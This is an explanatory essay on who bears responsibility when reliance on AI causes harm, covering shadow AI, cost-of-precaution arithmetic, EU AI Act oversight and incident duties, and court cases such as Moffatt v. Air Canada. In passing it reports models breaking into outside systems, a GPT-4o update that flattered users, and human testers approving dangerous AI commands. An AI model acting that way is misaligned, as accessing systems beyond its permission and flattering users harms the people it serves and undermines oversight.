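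None of these checks covers AI that the organisation doesn't know its staff are using. In a survey covered in Corporate Compliance Insights' *59% of Audit, GRC & IT Leaders Concerned About Shadow AI* (2026), about six in ten people in charge of audit, risk or IT were worried about such use. That figure doesn't show how common the use is, which is hard to measure because people hide it. Brinsa describes a lawyer at the US Justice Department who uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform against the department's policy. The department detected the first upload, but couldn't have if he had photographed the pages with his own phone.

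A strict ban may lead staff to use AI on their phones instead. An organisation can reduce the temptation by offering an approved tool that does the job well, and by letting staff report unofficial use without punishment unless they have been reckless. It can also check the work itself, whichever tool was used. Vaquill found that most entries involving American lawyers don't identify the AI used, and that some of the rest name products sold specifically to lawyers. A ban on ChatGPT would not cover those products. If a firm samples its filings and checks every citation in them, it would catch errors from any source, including lawyers who used no AI.

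## Who is responsible when reliance on AI causes harm?

Some errors will get past every check, and somebody has to bear the loss. Suppose the hospital's summary software leaves out a penicillin allergy that appears only in a scanned letter. A doctor with four minutes for the patient accepts the summary and prescribes penicillin, and the patient spends a week in intensive care. Four parties might have prevented this: the provider of the language model, the firm that built the summary software on it, the hospital, and the doctor.

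### The cheapest precaution

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to take the precaution. Suppose 50 hospitals use the software to produce a million summaries a year, and 5% of these come from records with scanned letters. The table gives illustrative costs of preventing the omission.

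| Who acts | Precaution | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Software firm** | Make the software read scanned letters | $200,000, once |
| **Hospitals** | Have a nurse copy allergies from scanned letters into the main record (5 minutes each) | $250,000 a year |
| **Doctors who know about the fault** | Open the scanned letters, where there are any (3 minutes each) | $300,000 a year |
| **Doctors who don't know about it** | Compare every summary with the full record (10 minutes each) | $20 million a year |

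The software firm can fix the fault once for everybody. Doctors could catch it for about the same amount if they knew where to look, but if they don't, their checks cost a hundred times as much as the firm's repair. Telling people about a known fault is therefore one of the cheapest precautions. The model's provider is badly placed to help because it may not know that the firm's customers record allergies in scanned letters.

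The patient bears the harm first and must then claim compensation. If the doctor is an employee, the hospital usually pays for the doctor's negligence. The hospital can try to recover the money from the software firm, but software contracts often cap what the seller owes. If the patient never learns that the doctor used an AI summary, the software firm may pay nothing, even though it could have fixed the problem at the lowest cost.

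### Designing for oversight and staffing it

The EU's AI Act gives providers and deployers duties meant to prevent the harm, but it does not settle who compensates the patient. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, or because its purpose is on a list that includes employment decisions and credit scoring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the European Commission once estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

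Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law mentions a cognitive bias by name.

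According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but workload, fatigue and the working environment also contribute, and the deployer mostly controls those. Yet only the article on providers mentions the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could plausibly read the two articles together and require deployers to address the causes they control. On that reading, a hospital that assigned a trained doctor to oversee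 the software but gave her four minutes per patient might have failed to provide the "necessary support".

They also worry that providers will try to meet the duty merely by telling people that automation bias exists. The experiments with general warnings suggest that such a notice would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier respond that the article requires *effective* oversight, so a provider should have to show that its measures work. However, a provider that takes this seriously may design a system that encourages people to reject too much of its advice. The deployer would then pay for the wasted work, and the people affected might lose the benefit of correct advice.

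Proving a breach is hard because one bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting the oversight as an experiment would usually cost too much. They think courts will rely on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for signs of inattention. The doctor's log might help her, since it would show how little time the hospital had allowed her.

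In some cases people cannot agree on what an unbiased decision would have been. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the provider of a hiring tool promises that the tool will select candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but selecting one more woman would have kept it. An overseer might reasonably accept the list, and EU discrimination law would not bind her to the provider's threshold.

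A missed allergy is different, because the record contains the right answer. A drill with 100 planted omissions, at four minutes per summary, would take the hospital's doctors less than seven hours and cost about $800 of their time, plus the pharmacist's preparation. For tasks like this, Laux and Ruschemeier are too pessimistic about the cost of testing oversight. But the hospital would need to run the test before anyone is harmed, because after an accident the doctors would know what was being tested.

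### Monitoring and reporting after sale

The provider's duties continue once the system is in use. *Article 72*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, partly from deployers. The data must allow providers to evaluate whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements, which include effective human oversight. A provider could therefore struggle to comply if it measured the software's error rate but not whether overseers catch the errors. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

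Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives a general limit of 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

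These deadlines help only if somebody connects the harm with the AI. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. These reports could help a provider notice the same omission in 50 hospitals.

Harm can count as a serious incident even when it results from a person's decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a faulty analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. But the guidance would exclude incidents caused by "unexpected errors by the system-users", and a provider might argue that the doctor's failure to check the analysis was such an error. That argument should usually fail. In experiments, even AI-trained physicians did worse when given faulty advice, so a busy doctor accepting a wrong summary should not count as unexpected.

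If the summary software counts as a medical device, the patient's injury would fall under the device reporting rules rather than Article 73, which for such products covers only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The device rules treat some user errors as problems with the product, since the European Commission notes that their definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features".

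### When the duties start, and which uses they leave out

The original Act would have applied most of its high-risk rules from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law that also weakened the literacy duty in Article 4, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment
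- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices

The delay followed slow work on the technical standards and guidance that companies need in order to comply, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The articles on monitoring and incidents are in a part of the Act that has applied since August 2026, but they depend on the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so in practice they are delayed too.

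Many older systems will stay exempt for longer. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a rule that a high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep using an old hiring tool without these duties as long as its design stays much the same. Changing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, which would matter a great deal for products whose providers update them every few months.

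Most everyday uses of chatbots fall outside the high-risk rules. The woman with her letter and the man who asks about his chest pain are not deployers. A lawyer who drafts a filing with ChatGPT is a deployer, but the high-risk list covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, not AI that helps lawyers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that within a company, a chatbot that answers general questions from staff is very different from a system that ranks job applicants.

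The boundary is least clear when somebody uses a general-purpose chatbot for a listed task. If a personnel manager pastes 40 CVs into ChatGPT and asks for the best five, who has made a high-risk system? The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes an approach in which the user sets the purpose and may therefore take on the provider's obligations. The manager's company would then have duties it could hardly perform, such as documenting how the model works. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 place more responsibility on providers. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a general-purpose system can itself be high-risk if its instructions, technical documents and marketing do not consistently exclude such uses.

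Under the draft guidelines, a company also cannot avoid high-risk status just by putting a person in charge of the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because human involvement does not change what the system is for. This is the right rule, because reviewers often accept wrong outputs. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish the final guidelines, so companies will have only a few months to apply them before the first deadline.

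Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, even if the system involved falls outside the high-risk rules. This duty could in principle cover harm to someone using a chatbot at home.

### Federal agencies and six companies

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on US federal agencies' own use of AI. It calls a use *high-impact* when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train their operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer those affected a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and were to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply unless a senior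 official granted a waiver.

These rules directly address use, and their deadline has passed, while Europe's main duties are at least a year away. But the rules apply only to federal agencies. They would cover a veterans' hospital whose doctors based their decisions mainly on the AI's output, but not a private hospital whose doctors did the same. The veterans' hospital could also argue that it isn't covered because its AI summaries only inform doctors, who make the decisions themselves. That argument is weak if doctors rarely open the full record, because their review is then only a formality.

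On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines for six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

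These commitments hardly concern how people use AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the team and auditor will "monitor model safety". The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a sensible response to a year in which several companies' models broke into outside systems, and it could prevent harm that no user could have stopped. But an auditor could complete the assignment without checking whether people such as doctors, lawyers or lonely teenagers rely on the models too much.

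### Who has had to pay

The clearest decision about reliance on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother died in November 2022. The airline's chatbot had said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting their ticket, but the same message linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused to give Moffatt a refund.

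Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that the airline had been negligent, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance had caused a loss. The airline suggested that it could not be liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and that customers have no reason to trust one part less than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

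This put the cost on the party best able to avoid it, but the decision has limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract it relied on and gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so a better-prepared company might have had more success. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's words, but the patient with the allergy probably has no copy of the summary, and after six months the hospital may no longer have the log.

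A later American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, had the opposite outcome. A radio host in Georgia sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim, found that it was untrue and never published it. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader who had seen its warnings about errors would not have taken the output as fact. The two decisions are compatible, because Air Canada was answering its own customers about its own fares, while OpenAI had warned a journalist who knew how to check the output and did so.

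Still, a general warning should not always protect a provider. If it did, providers could avoid responsibility with a sentence that most users already believe and that rarely changes what they do. It would be fairer to ask whether that user could have found that error. The journalist could have, but a patient reading advice about her medicines often can't.

Other American courts have let claims against providers go forward. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who said that hiring software had screened him out of more than 100 jobs sued its maker. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that the company could be liable as an agent of the employers, because the employers had allegedly handed part of the hiring decision to its software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida judge in May 2025 allowed a mother to pursue claims that the design of Character.AI's chatbots had contributed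 to her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Neither ruling established that the company had caused the harm. The state attorneys general's suits against OpenAI have not yet resolved how far such claims can go.

A revised EU Product Liability Directive will make claims against providers easier. It treats software as a product and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for injury or property damage caused by a defect, even if they were not careless. Courts can order them to disclose evidence, and can in some cases presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer also remains fully liable to the victim even if someone else was partly at fault. The patient could therefore claim in full from the software firm even if the doctor should have checked, and the firm could then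 seek a contribution from the hospital.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt. Courts will also have to decide what counts as a defect in software that is known to make some mistakes. A system that misses one allergy in a million records may be as safe as people are entitled to expect, but one that skips every scanned letter probably isn't.

### Professionals remain answerable

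Doctors and lawyers cannot pass their professional duties on to software, whether or not its provider is also liable. The American Bar Association advised in July 2024 that lawyers who use generative AI must verify its output to a degree that suits the task, and that managing lawyers must supervise its use in their firms. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, had said that April that doctors who use AI remain responsible for the care they give. Courts have also held lawyers responsible for filing fake citations generated by AI.

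There are good reasons for this rule. A client can't inspect or discipline the software. She chose a lawyer because the lawyer promised to exercise judgement, and the risk of losing a licence gives the lawyer a reason to keep that promise. If lawyers could blame ChatGPT for invented cases, they would have less reason to spend a minute looking each case up.

The rule works badly when a professional has no realistic chance of finding the error. A negligence claim normally depends on what a reasonable doctor would have done in the same circumstances. If every doctor on the ward accepts summaries because nobody has time to read the records, a doctor who did the same may have acted reasonably, even though the patient was harmed. The better claim is then against the hospital that set the four-minute limit, or the firm that sold software unable to read scanned letters, and disciplining the doctor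 would not make the next patient safer.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which she had little control, and so protect the system and its makers. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where attention focused on the operators' errors even though the automation had shaped what they saw and understood.

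A 2018 crash in Arizona shows how this can happen with AI. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators blamed her inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the drop in attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

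Uber did reach a settlement with Herzberg's family, which qualifies Elish's argument, because one party can pay for an accident while another is blamed for it. A hospital, for example, may compensate a patient while the doctor loses her reputation. But who gets blamed affects safety as well as fairness, because an organisation that blames an accident on one careless person will probably replace that person and keep the arrangement that made her inattentive.

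The evidence on detecting errors supports Elish for some tasks and not for others. Junior clinicians in the study that Ashoo describes missed most of the false statements, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. It is unreasonable to make such people the main safeguard and then blame them when it fails. A lawyer who files an invented case is much better placed to catch the error than any of them. Calling her a crumple zone would excuse ordinary carelessness, because she had a quick and reliable check and didn't use it.

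### Should providers bear more of the burden?

Critics of the emphasis on how AI is used go further than Elish, arguing that the more regulators ask of users and deployers, the less reason providers have to build safer products. The missed allergy case supports their argument, since the software firm could fix for $200,000 what it would cost uninformed doctors $20 million a year to catch. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users also supports it. Many users liked the update, so a proper test by the company would have revealed the problem better than any amount of user vigilance.

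Defenders of deployer responsibility reply that only the hospital knows its wards. They are right about the things that matter most to oversight, such as how many minutes a doctor has, whether she is tired and whether anyone acts on her reports. The hospital can also audit a sample of summaries with little effort, which the provider can't do without access to patients' records. If the provider had to pay for every harm, the hospital could cut the doctor's time from four minutes to two without paying for the harm that resulted. But their argument doesn't extend to patterns across 50 hospitals, which no single hospital can see.

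Defenders also warn that strict liability, under which a provider pays for harm even when it took reasonable care, would block useful tools. Some arithmetic shows when that would happen:

> liability cost per summary = chance that the summary causes harm × average loss

Suppose a summary saves a doctor $20 worth of time, and each harmful error costs $200,000. If one summary in 20,000 causes harm, liability adds $10 to the cost of each summary, and the software is still worth buying if the firm's other costs are low. If one in 5,000 causes harm, liability adds $40 and the software disappears from the market. On these figures that is a good result, because each summary causes an average of $40 in harm to save $20 worth of time.

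The defenders' worry is justified when a tool prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose the software causes harm once in 8,000 summaries, while doctors working alone would cause similar harm once in 4,000. The software halves the harm, yet its provider would owe $25 per summary and receive nothing for the injuries it prevented. If the hospital had to pay for all its doctors' errors, using the software would save it $50 per summary in liability and $20 in time, so it would be willing to pay a price that covered the provider's $25. But many injured patients never make a claim. If the hospital pays for few of its doctors' errors while the provider pays for all of the software's, the hospital could reject the software even though it is safer. The remedy is to treat both kinds of error alike rather than exempt providers.

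Nobody yet knows how large these effects are, because Europe's stricter rules are only now taking effect. They may fall hardest on small software firms, which have less money to cover a large claim than the companies whose models they use. Insurance would help, but insurers would need error rates and incident reports, which providers and hospitals have been slow to share.

The defenders' main argument fails in private life, because there is no deployer. A man who asks a chatbot about his chest pain has no hospital to set his workload, audit the answers or pay for a mistake. Only he and the provider can prevent the harm, and he asked because he didn't know the answer. It is reasonable to expect him to call a doctor if the pain gets worse. The provider should test whether the chatbot tells people with dangerous symptoms to call a doctor, since it can do this once for all of its users.
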